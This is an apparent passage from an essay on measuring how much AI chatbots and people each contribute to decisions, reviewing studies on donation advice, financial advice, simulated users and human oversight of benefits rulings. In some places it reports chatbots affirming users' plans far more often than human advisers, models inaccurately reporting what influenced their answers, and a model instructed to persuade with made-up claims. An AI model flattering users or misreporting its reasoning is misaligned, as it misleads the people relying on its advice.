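Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision with real money at stake. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant or decide without advice. Of the 572 people in the final sample, 423 made a donation decision and the other 149 were advisers.

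| Group | Mean donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the chatbot | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Advice from a person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was between the chatbot and no advice, at £4.6 less with the chatbot, and the test results imply a confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate average effect. Unlike the unadvised group, the two advised groups also stated a provisional amount before their conversations, so comparisons with the unadvised group mix the effect of advice with any effect of naming an amount first.

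More surprisingly, the chatbot answered differently in conversation than when asked directly. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how to split the money, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 queries. It named an amount in 64 percent of its chats, and those amounts averaged only £36.7. The human advisers named an amount half as often, but averaged almost the same, £35.9.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating each user's perspective. This fits their finding that the chatbot affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. But the averages don't show how much each user's view influenced the suggestion. The chatbot might have suggested moderate amounts to anyone who chatted with it, whatever they planned to give. The instructions for both kinds of adviser also included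 an example of someone donating £47, which may have made their suggestions more similar.

It is unclear which figure to use as the AI's advice. Suppose someone plans to give £20, the chatbot suggests £40 in conversation, and the person settles on £30. The weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Using the £97 that the model recommends when asked directly gives 10/77, or 0.13. The person never saw the £97, so £40 seems the better choice for measuring their response. But if the chatbot suggested £40 because the person had mentioned £20, some of the AI's apparent influence came from the person.

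The chatbot may have influenced some people even though the averages were similar, because changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as with the rulings in the benefits office. Two people in the chatbot group cut their donations by £96 and £73 after the conversation, though they might have done so without advice, since they had a few more minutes to think. Comparing provisional and final donations would also miss anyone who would have reconsidered alone but kept to their plan because the chatbot endorsed it.

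### What counts as the AI's output?

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, isolate the effect of what a person tells the AI. They used a survey that asked the same people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41 percent gave a different answer. They built profiles of 800 households, changed only this answer, and asked seven language models what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

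Switching between a person's two answers moved the recommendation by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among people whose answers differed, the shift was 24 to 35 points. Sending the same prompt twice moved the recommendation by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the replies explains little of that shift.

It would be odd to credit a 30-point change in the recommendation to the client alone or the AI alone, because the client gave a different answer and the model determined how strongly the recommendation responded to it. The AI can also affect what the client tells it. When Bakshi and colleagues scripted a clarifying question and had the client correct the answer, the change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9.

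Rewording a question can change a chatbot's advice even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) described the same odds to seven models in two ways, such as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed category in 32 percent of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and the models switched between yes and no in fewer than 1 percent of cases. An officer who asks how likely a claimant is to be eligible could therefore get firmer or more tentative advice than one who asks how likely the claimant is to be ineligible.

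So the AI has no single output to compare with the person's judgment. But the rule that produces its replies stays fixed, at least until someone updates the system. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, call this rule a policy. It takes the conversation so far and produces the next message, or a set of possible messages with a probability for each.

The distinction between a policy and a reply matters even when the officer asks the same question again. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) finds that repeated queries can produce different recommendations, mostly because the model writes new advice each time. Suppose the benefits chatbot recommends denial in 7 of every 10 replies about one file and approval in the other 3. Suppose also that officers deny the claim 90 percent of the time after a recommendation to deny, 30 percent of the time after a recommendation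 to approve, and 60 percent of the time with no advice.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of denial |
|---|---|
| This reply, recommending denial, instead of no advice | 30 percentage points |
| This reply instead of one recommending approval | 60 percentage points |
| The chatbot, with its usual mix of replies, instead of no advice | 12 percentage points |

The last figure comes from 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30, which gives a 72 percent chance of denial with the chatbot. A claimant who wants to know how much this recommendation changed the chance of denial needs the 30-point figure, while an agency deciding whether to use the chatbot on such files needs the 12-point figure.

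### Two parties without separate scores

Calculating the Shapley value requires a score for what each party would achieve alone, and Maier and colleagues' experiment shows how much the result depends on the AI's solo score. Suppose we divide the mean donation of £25.8 between the person and the chatbot. The person alone gives £30.4, and with neither party the charity gets nothing.

| AI's assumed solo donation | AI's credit | Person's credit |
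|---|---|---|
| £97, its answer when asked directly | £46.2 | −£20.4 |
| £36.7, its average suggestion in conversation | £16.05 | £9.75 |

Both rows add up to £25.8, as the Shapley value requires. In the first, the AI gets credit for far more than the whole donation, and the person gets negative credit for bringing it down. In the second, the AI's share is 62 percent. Yet the measured effect of adding the chatbot was a £4.6 reduction, which could easily be due to chance. The £36.7 isn't a true solo score, because the model suggested those amounts only while talking to people.

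The information share has a different problem when the adviser adapts to the user. If a chatbot always recommended the amount the user first mentioned, and the user then gave that amount, the recommendation would predict every donation perfectly. The human share would therefore be zero, even though the users had made every decision themselves.

The analyst would also have to decide how much of the chatbot's text to include. Long conversations are practically unique, so each complete text in an agency's records would appear with only one ruling. Knowing the text would then identify the ruling, and the human share would again be zero. Including only the final recommendation avoids this, but discards the explanations and questions that may have changed the officer's mind. It would also leave the analyst with nothing to include when the chatbot made no recommendation, as in 36 percent of the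 donation chats.

A conversation can also end in a decision that neither party started with. An officer might plan to deny a claim, read the chatbot's case for full approval, and agree with it on a reduced payment. The simple formula for advice doesn't cover this outcome, because in it the person ends up with either the AI's recommendation or their own initial judgment.

A chatbot may change what the person counts as a good decision. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude judged the user's partner or relatives to be "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, without helping users work out their own values. They also give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A conversation might persuade this person to put economic needs above the forest. The resulting decision could be worse by the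 person's original values but better by the new ones, so a score for the AI's contribution depends on which values we use.

The benefits office is better placed to measure the chatbot's contribution than someone seeking personal advice, because the law sets the standard for a correct ruling. A chatbot can't change that standard by persuading the officer to care more about speed. The office can keep counting correct rulings, as long as it also records outcomes such as reduced payments and requests for documents.

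### Testing what changed the AI's answer

Researchers can rerun a model far more easily than a person, so they can measure how the person influenced the AI. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) give a model a question with an outside suggestion, such as an answer the user proposes. They then remove the suggestion and ask the question four more times. If the model originally gave the suggested answer, they count how many of the repeats still give it. They classify the suggestion as influential if at most one does and as not influential if at least three do. They don't score cases where exactly two do.

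Suppose the benefits officer writes, "I'm inclined to deny this because of the deposits. What do you think?" and the chatbot recommends denial. The agency could replace the officer's message with a neutral question about the same file and ask it several times. If the chatbot still recommends denial nearly every time, its agreement with the officer is some evidence that denial is right. If it rarely does, its first answer mostly repeated the officer's opinion.

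Four repeats are too few for borderline cases. If the chatbot would recommend denial half the time without the officer's remark, the test would score the remark as influential 31 percent of the time, as not influential equally often, and leave it unscored the rest of the time. An agency could instead run each version 100 times and compare how often the chatbot recommends denial. If it does so 90 times with the remark and 40 times without it, the remark raised the chance of that recommendation by 50 percentage points.

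Zhou and colleagues found that current models are bad at reporting what they relied on, though asking the chatbot would be simpler. They asked 11 leading models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the models named it only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini named it 71 percent of the time, but also named the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

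Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on the results of their removal tests, a method they call CREDIT. They scored the models by averaging their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing scores 0.50. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 0.49 to 0.86. On just the answers that agreed with the user's suggestion, which are the hardest to classify, it improved from 0.49 to 0.77. The trained model still made errors in about one in six responses across several kinds of supplied information.

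This improves on tracing influence through the text alone, as CoTrace does, because it checks what happens when the suspected influence is absent. However, the main tests use questions with short answers, which are easier to compare than a discussion of a benefits file. A suggestion can also reinforce an answer without changing it, so "not influential" means only that removing the suggestion made no measured difference. Finally, the test examines only the chatbot's reply, so it can show that the officer's remark produced the recommendation to deny, but not that the recommendation then affected the officer's ruling.

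Researchers can use a similar method to study how people phrase their requests. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote single messages from people working on a board-based task with an assistant, while keeping the earlier conversation and the state of the board the same. For example, they turned a request for the solution into a question about a possible move. The rewrites changed the kind of reply the assistant gave, and the pattern held across four assistant models. An officer who asks "Should I deny this?" may therefore get different help from one who asks "What would count against denying this?"

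### Removing one message

Measuring how one chatbot message affected the final decision is harder, because the rest of the conversation may depend on that message. In the invented conversation about housing support, the AI mentions $450 deposits and the officer asks whether they count as income. If we delete the AI's remark, the officer's question no longer makes sense. We would have to work out what the officer would have written instead, how the AI would have replied, and so on until the ruling.

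Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, avoid this by keeping the user's messages fixed. They took conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its later replies. They concentrated on 237 conversations in which the model had performed worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64 percent of these, replacing at least one reply improved the final result, although most individual replacements changed nothing.

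Some of those improvements may have come from generating the replies again, though a comparison with unedited reruns of one model suggested that the editing also helped. Li and colleagues state that their results exclude any effect that comes from the user adapting later. That is reasonable when studying how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers, but for advice it leaves out the main effect of interest, how the officer responds.

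A trial can include the officer's response if it randomises the message at a chosen point. Suppose that whenever the chatbot has found undeclared deposits, the agency randomly decides whether the chatbot's next message also mentions the hardship exemption. Officers then continue the conversation freely. The difference in denial rates between cases with and without the mention is the effect of mentioning the exemption at that point, including everything that follows from it. Fresh and Shin note that this effect is local, meaning that it applies to conversations that reached the chosen point and might differ earlier in the conversation or with officers whose conversations never reached that point.

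They also explain why comparing finished conversations is misleading. Suppose researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll answers with insults and makes it worse. Comparing polite conversations with rude ones would then partly mean comparing therapists with trolls. Similarly, officers who have long discussions with the benefits chatbot may deny fewer claims because they are more careful, whatever the chatbot writes.

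### What would the person have done instead?

If an AI recommendation appears automatically in every file, an agency can hide it to see how people decide without it. The comparison is less clear for a chatbot that people consult by choice, because "without the AI" could mean thinking alone, searching the web, asking a colleague or opening a different chatbot. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared people who learned about debated topics from a chatbot with people who used a search engine. It found no significant difference in how far they expanded their arguments or in their critical reasoning. The chatbot may still have taught its users something, since people with neither tool might have done worse than both groups.

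*Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on changing the prompts given to language models, discusses a similar difficulty. If an intervention has several versions with different effects, there is no single effect to measure. Researchers can specify one version more precisely, show that the effect is stable across versions, or find conditions under which an average across versions is meaningful.

A benefits agency could use the same remedies for its baseline. Suppose the chatbot adds 16 correct rulings per 100 compared with an officer working alone, 12 compared with one using a search engine and none compared with one who asks an experienced colleague. The agency could report the gain over one of these alternatives. It could also report an average gain of 8.8 per 100 if it knew that officers without the chatbot would work alone on 10 percent of claims, search on 60 percent and ask a colleague on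 30 percent, and that the gains didn't depend on which claims they chose for each.

The human-adviser group in the donation experiment shows how much detail a baseline may need. Its advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of charities, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Only 64 percent of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told them so. Maier and colleagues found the same donation results among those who believed it. A friend or a financial adviser might still have had a different effect.

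Using a chatbot can also change the person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants sought advice from chatbots for a week. In two of the three groups, using the chatbot was associated with feeling less comfortable about asking other people for advice. The third group, whose chatbot used survey answers to personalise its replies, showed no similar decrease. A week is short, and people who feel less comfortable asking for advice may not ask less often. But if people do stop consulting friends, taking the chatbot away will not make them act as they would have before they had it.

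Suppose officers who have never used the chatbot get 70 claims in 100 right. Officers who have used it for a year get 86 right with it but only 64 when it is unavailable for a day, because they no longer check some details themselves. The chatbot adds 22 correct rulings per 100 claims compared with losing it tomorrow, and 16 compared with never having adopted it. The figure of 22 is useful for planning for an outage, but it overstates the benefit of adopting the chatbot, because 6 of those rulings only make up for skill the officers have lost.

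Influence that builds up over many conversations is also hard to attribute to any one of them. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who acts on distorted beliefs or values can end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions, and those circumstances then shape their next decision. A trial that removes only the latest conversation would miss the earlier influence.

### Swapping one adviser for another

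One kind of effect remains well defined through all of this, the effect of replacing one specified adviser with another. In Fresh and Shin's notation, if *Y*(π) is the outcome for a person advised under policy π, the average effect of using it instead of policy π′ is

*E*[*Y*(π) − *Y*(π′)].

Researchers only need to assign people to the two advisers at random and compare the results. This works even if the chatbot adapts to each person, its replies vary at random, and the conversations go in any direction, because all of that is part of the policy being compared.

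| What researchers compare | Example in the benefits office | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers | A chatbot and a search engine, used for six months | Random assignment, with both advisers kept stable |
| Two opening messages | Starting with a summary or with a question | Random assignment of the opening message |
| Two messages at one point | Mentioning the exemption or not | Random assignment whenever a conversation reaches that point |
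| Two complete conversations | The conversation that happened and a different one | Conversations that don't depend on who is having them |

An ordinary trial can meet the requirements in the first three rows but not the last, because officers help to produce their conversations.

To compare the advisers precisely, the agency must specify the chatbot's version, instructions, tools and memory settings, and describe the alternative in as much detail. It must also state which officers and claims the result covers, what counts as a decision or a correct ruling, and how long the officers use each adviser. A six-month trial can include changes in officers' habits during that period, but it provides little evidence about the next five years.

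Fresh and Shin also require that one person's conversations not change the adviser that another person gets, a condition that modern chatbots can easily break. If the chatbot remembers an argument that persuaded one officer and uses it on the next, the later officers have a different adviser. An update halfway through the trial causes a similar problem. The agency could freeze the chatbot's version and keep its memory of each officer separate. Or it could assign whole offices instead of individual officers and treat the supplier's normal updates as part of the service it is testing, although the result would then depend on which updates arrived during the trial.

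For the online participants and lottery in the donation experiment, one conversation with ChatGPT-5.5 instead of another participant lowered the average donation by £2.5, a difference small enough to be chance. The figure doesn't show which part of the chatbot's behaviour mattered, or how much of any one donation was due to the AI. It combines the effects of the chatbot's facts, agreeable tone and suggested amounts, some of which may have raised donations while others lowered them.

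### Replaying conversations with simulated users

Replaying a conversation with a different AI, or with none, may not show how a single decision would otherwise have gone, because the person's side has to be simulated, usually by another language model. The AI's side is easy to rerun if the agency has kept the version and settings.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a simulated user from recorded sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. The system extracts what the programmer wanted, what would satisfy each request and what prompted it. During a replay, it checks the new agent's work against this list and writes the next message accordingly. Resending the programmer's old messages doesn't work, because a new agent may never make the mistake that an old message complained about.

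The researchers tested the simulator on 89 sessions by replaying each with two agents, one told to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better in 66 percent of comparisons, against about 50 percent expected by chance. With three rival simulators, the figure was between 51 and 56 percent. The simulator still made mistakes, and in about half of the replays it asked for extra work that the real user hadn't.

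Such replays can be useful to the person they imitate. When 16 programmers read replays of their own sessions with three different agents, 14 changed how they ranked the agents. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when evaluating AI assistants. Both studies aim to judge how well the assistant performs, and the simulator mainly has to supply realistic requests.

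Measuring influence demands more of the simulator, because it has to make the decision itself. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations run by an AI for a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulator read the real conversation up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. It imitated customers quite well if they eventually paid. For those who didn't, 14 percent of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25 percent of the real ones, and 40 percent showed the customer considering the purchase, compared with 22 percent.

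Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the overall error, but mostly by making eventual buyers too reluctant. Estimates of an adviser's influence based on such a simulator would probably be too high. A simulated officer might carefully consider a recommendation that a real officer would ignore because their shift was nearly over.

The simulated person's character may also change with the adviser's wording, so an experiment meant to compare one person under two conditions may end up comparing two different people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, imagine the same simulated 30-year-old man talking to two health coaches. One coach uses technical language about training, so the simulator starts to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the simulator plays someone less active. If the less active man is happier with his coach,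 we can't tell whether the coach was better or the man was easier to please.

Lin and colleagues check for this by asking the simulated user about traits that no coach could change, such as race. In several model families, they found that the answers shifted with the condition. Adding details relevant to the experiment to the user's description can reduce the problem, but irrelevant details sometimes made it worse. In the benefits office, an agency could ask the simulated officer about years of experience after each replay. If officers advised by one chatbot report more experience than those advised by another, the comparison is unreliable.

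Long replays add further errors, which can accumulate because each simulated response becomes the starting point for the next. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models failed to reproduce people's initial opinions and, without those opinions to start from, changed their views differently from real participants. An investigator who replays the housing-support conversation without the AI's remark would therefore get a plausible story about the officer, but only weak evidence that the officer would have approved the claim.

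Simulators are more credible for comparing advisers if researchers first check them against people. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulator reacts plausibly to a system unlike the one that produced its training data, for example by becoming more frustrated when a bad shopping assistant replaces a good one. A benefits agency could run a small trial of two chatbots with real officers and see whether its simulator predicts the difference in denials. If it does, the agency could use the simulator to choose the most promising of many other versions to test with real officers.

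## What does a measured share say about human oversight?

An agency could measure exactly how much its officers contribute to its rulings and still not know how well they safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve each decision or can step in to stop it. US policy on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

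Douer and Meyer argue that promises of human oversight can be empty. They assume that people have meaningful control only if they have some causal responsibility for what happens. But in their model, a person's information share is close to zero if the machine is much better at the task and weighs errors the same way as the person does. Requiring someone to approve each decision doesn't change either party's abilities, so it doesn't raise the share.

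People who are required to make a decision may have little influence on it for several reasons. They may lack the authority to refuse. They may have the authority but no way to judge the machine's output, because all their information comes from the machine. Or they may be able to judge it but rarely change anything, because it is rarely wrong. Giving them a more active role doesn't necessarily increase their influence. Douer and Meyer find that in some designs, an operator who must approve every action has the same share as one who only watches and can intervene. They warn that if machines keep improving, people may stay in the loop only to satisfy regulations.

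### When a small share is enough

This is a convincing case against rules that require only a person's presence. But the premise that ties control to causal responsibility is easier to dispute. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal may press it once in a hundred lessons and have little effect on most journeys, yet can still prevent a crash.

The same could be true of a benefits officer. Suppose the AI's recommendation is right for 99 claims in 100 and the officer overrides only the wrong one. Every ruling is then correct, but over many claims the officer's information share is only about 8 percent. The officer could raise it only by overriding recommendations that were right. Douer and Meyer's own model supports this reply, because they calculate the low shares for an ideal operator.

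However, the reply assumes the officer will notice the one wrong recommendation. An officer who overrides one claim in 100 at random also has a share of about 8 percent, but gets only 98 rulings right, which is worse than signing everything. It is risky to assume that people will do better than this. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that, on average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

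### The same share with different results

We can learn little about human oversight from the size of the share, as the original office illustrates. The next table compares its officer, who overrides 16 of the AI's recommendations, with three others who also override 16, spread evenly over approvals and denials.

| | The office's officer | Random overrides (average) | Best possible | Worst possible |
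|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 20 | 11 | 3.2 | 16 | 0 |
| Right answers spoiled, out of 80 | 5 | 12.8 | 0 | 16 |
| Correct rulings | 86 | 70.4 | 96 | 64 |
| Override rate | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Human information share | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

If the officer overrode 16 of the AI's 100 recommendations at random, they would on average reverse 16 percent of its 20 errors and 16 percent of its 80 right answers. That gives 80 + 3.2 − 12.8, or about 70 correct rulings, roughly what the officer would achieve without the AI. The override rate and the information share are the same for an officer who makes the AI's results much better and one who makes them much worse. Neither figure depends on which recommendations were wrong, so refining the calculation can't distinguish the two officers unless it includes the correct answers.

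### Counting errors directly

Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" do use the correct answers. In the most common version, over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The officer accepts 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 45 percent. The officer also rejects 5 of the 80 right ones, so under-reliance is about 6 percent. With random overrides, over-reliance is 84 percent and under-reliance is 16 percent.

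An agency needs to know how often an officer rejects wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones, because an officer can catch every error by overriding everything, or avoid rejecting any right answer by overriding nothing. The office's officer rejects 55% of wrong recommendations and 6% of right ones, which gives a score of 49 points. An officer who overrides at random scores zero on average, however often they override.

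Even an officer with a good score can do harm if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose the agency buys an AI that is right on 99 claims in 100, and the officer still rejects 55 percent of wrong recommendations and 6.25 percent of right ones. Per 100 claims, the officer would correct about half an error and overturn about 6 right answers, leaving about 93 correct rulings. At these rates, the officer improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong on more than about 10 percent of claims. If the AI improves, the officer has to become much more selective about when to override it.

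In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They explain that two other common measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, don't account for whether its advice was correct. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats switching and the weight of advice as measures of how much people rely on AI, not whether they should.

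Over-reliance also has a weakness as a measure, because an officer may accept wrong advice after reaching the same wrong answer alone. About half of the reviewed experiments therefore used two measures that start from the person's first answer and count only cases where the AI's advice differs from it. Suppose the benefits officer's first answers and the AI's recommendations combine as follows.

| Officer's first view | AI's recommendation | Claims | Correct in the end |
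|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 11 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is the proportion of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's right answer, here 20/25, or 80 percent. The second is the proportion in which a person who starts out right resists the AI's wrong answer, here 11/15, or 73 percent.

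These measures separate the 4 errors the officer made because of the AI from the 5 that both made independently, which is useful for studying the AI's influence. Over-reliance seems a better measure of oversight, though, because the agency wants the officer to catch all 20 errors. A claimant still loses the payment when the officer and the AI make the same error independently.

### How well do people catch mistaken advice?

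Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food assistance, which resembles the benefits officer's work. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right between 53 and 100 percent of the time.

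The control group got 49 percent of the questions right. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) got 57 percent, and those with the best (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent. Even poor advice helped on average, but wrong suggestions did harm. On the questions the researchers used to test this, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from the control group's 38 percent. On the easy ones, accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30. The caseworkers were therefore worst at resisting bad advice on the questions they were most able to answer alone.

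These figures slightly understate how often the caseworkers noticed errors, since someone could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong option. But the caseworkers had trouble telling good chatbots from bad ones, and their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between better and worse chatbots. An agency that monitored only agreement would therefore have seen about the same figure whether the chatbot was nearly perfect or wrong almost half the time.

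The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, although they could have answered them all correctly by following it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". In this case, a larger human share meant worse answers.

People may fail to adjust because they seldom find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, 420 university students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice from a language model on five of them. On the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student had given with great confidence.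 Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question. These are the results for students who had a conversation with the model.

| | Accepted the wrong answer after four right ones | Accepted the wrong answer after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not significant, so four wrong answers in a row did not make the students detectably more wary. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they also learned to trust the good one, and two thirds of them then followed it when it gave a wrong answer.

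That is a serious problem for the claim that a person with a small share can still stop rare mistakes, because people who have come to trust an accurate AI are less likely to catch its next mistake. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An unintended error might be easier to resist, and a trained officer might know the rules better than a student knows physics. Across the experiment, students accepted the final wrong answer 42 percent of the time after a conversation, but only 17 percent of the time after a one-line hint. An agency that replaces a bare recommendation with a chatbot may therefore make its officers worse at catching errors, even if the chatbot is no less accurate.

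Most other evidence comes from people further removed from the job. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used simulated AI systems, so an agency would be wise to test its own officers.

### Planting known errors

Ordinary work gives an agency few chances to test whether an officer catches a good AI's errors. If the AI is wrong once in 100 claims, the officer will see only about 20 errors in 2,000 claims, and the agency may not know which claims they were. A planted-error test avoids both problems by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the officer rejects.

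In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were usable after screening. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been altered. The participants rated how much they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own.

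The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and with 10 percent of the scores the AI had got about right. These rates are slightly worse than the fictional officer's 55 and 6 percent. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

A log of revisions would have shown almost none of this. The experts revised 21 percent of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. An expert who had already given a sensible score could reject the AI's by keeping their own, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But an agency should ask officers whether they agree with the AI rather than infer this from their edits.

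The results of a planted-error test depend on which errors the testers plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may have the same weakness, so a test for benefits officers should include recommendations that leave something out, such as the hardship exemption. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

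Small tests are also imprecise. If an officer catches 11 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 34 to 74 percent. That range may be enough to show that the officer isn't signing everything, but it is too wide to rank officers. Pooling the results would give the agency a much better estimate for the whole office. The agency could also plant more errors, but officers who expect frequent mistakes might check more carefully than usual.

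The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests something similar. *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. A benefits office should attach the misleading recommendations to fictional claims, or correct them before issuing a ruling. Telling officers afterwards which ones they missed would also give them the feedback that Jones and colleagues' students needed.

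### When the share becomes a target

An agency that treats a low override rate as a warning sign may be tempted to set a minimum rate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes guidance that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. This is sensible advice for reviewing a claim, but a manager could easily turn it into a quota for overrides.

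Suppose the agency requires 16 overrides per 100 claims, and then the AI improves until it gets 95 right. An officer who catches all 5 errors must still override 11 correct rulings, so the office ends up with 89 correct rulings. It would have had 95 with no officer and 100 with the same officer and no quota. A limit on overrides can also reduce the number of correct rulings. If the original officer could make only 5 overrides, and the same proportion were right, the number would fall from 86 to about 82.

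Officers could also meet a quota without reviewing anything. They might override the AI on claims worth only a few dollars, or reject a recommendation and restore it after the log has counted the change. If the agency measured their share of the text instead, they could reword each of the AI's drafts. These token edits might even make the record less reliable. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually thought a week later that the idea had been theirs.

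There is little direct evidence of such gaming. Douer and Meyer predict that people who contribute little to a system may lose motivation or interfere more than necessary, and that both would probably worsen its results. The students in their laboratory study interfered too much even without a quota, which suggests that a quota would encourage a mistake people already make.

Officers could also game error-based measures, for example by learning to recognise the fictional claims. Combining the two error rates at least removes the reward for rejecting everything. Using the results for training and staffing, and not for pay, would also give officers less reason to game the test. The ICO advises organisations to give reviewers the authority, incentives and support to override an AI when necessary, which is different from rewarding them for each override.

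### What an agency would need to record

Under ICO guidance, organisations should log each override and the reason for it. That log is necessary, but an agency that checked only the overrides would learn that 11 of 16 were right and miss the 9 errors the officer let through. To find those, it must also re-examine a random sample of claims on which the officer and the AI agreed. Appeals are a poor substitute, because people rarely appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received, and many who are wrongly denied never appeal.

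| Record | What the agency can learn from it |
|---|---|
| AI's recommendation and officer's ruling on every claim | Override rate and information share |
| Correct answers for a random sample of all claims | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Officer's first view on some claims | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance |
| Rulings on a random sample of claims without advice | Whether the AI improves decisions |
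| Responses to planted errors | Whether officers catch mistakes that are rare in ordinary work |
| Time spent and number of claims per officer | Whether officers have a realistic chance to check |

The agency should calculate error rates separately for approvals and denials, since an overall figure can hide a group of people whose cases nobody reviews. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruiters using software that sorts applicants by score. Managers looked closely at the promising candidates but "rubber-stamped" the rejection of those marked red. A benefits officer who examined every recommended approval and signed every recommended denial could also have a respectable override rate, but this would not help the people who were denied.

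Each record also needs to state which version of the AI produced the recommendation. An officer who has learned to spot when one version misreads bank statements may not notice when the next version reads them correctly but applies an outdated rule. The agency would therefore have to repeat the planted-error test after each major update.

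## Should blame and legal duties follow the measured share?

Several laws already make an organisation's duties depend on how far a machine made a decision. Each of the five compared below sets a threshold rather than using a percentage, and an organisation that crosses it owes the same duties whether it crosses narrowly or by a wide margin.

### Laws that depend on the degree of automation

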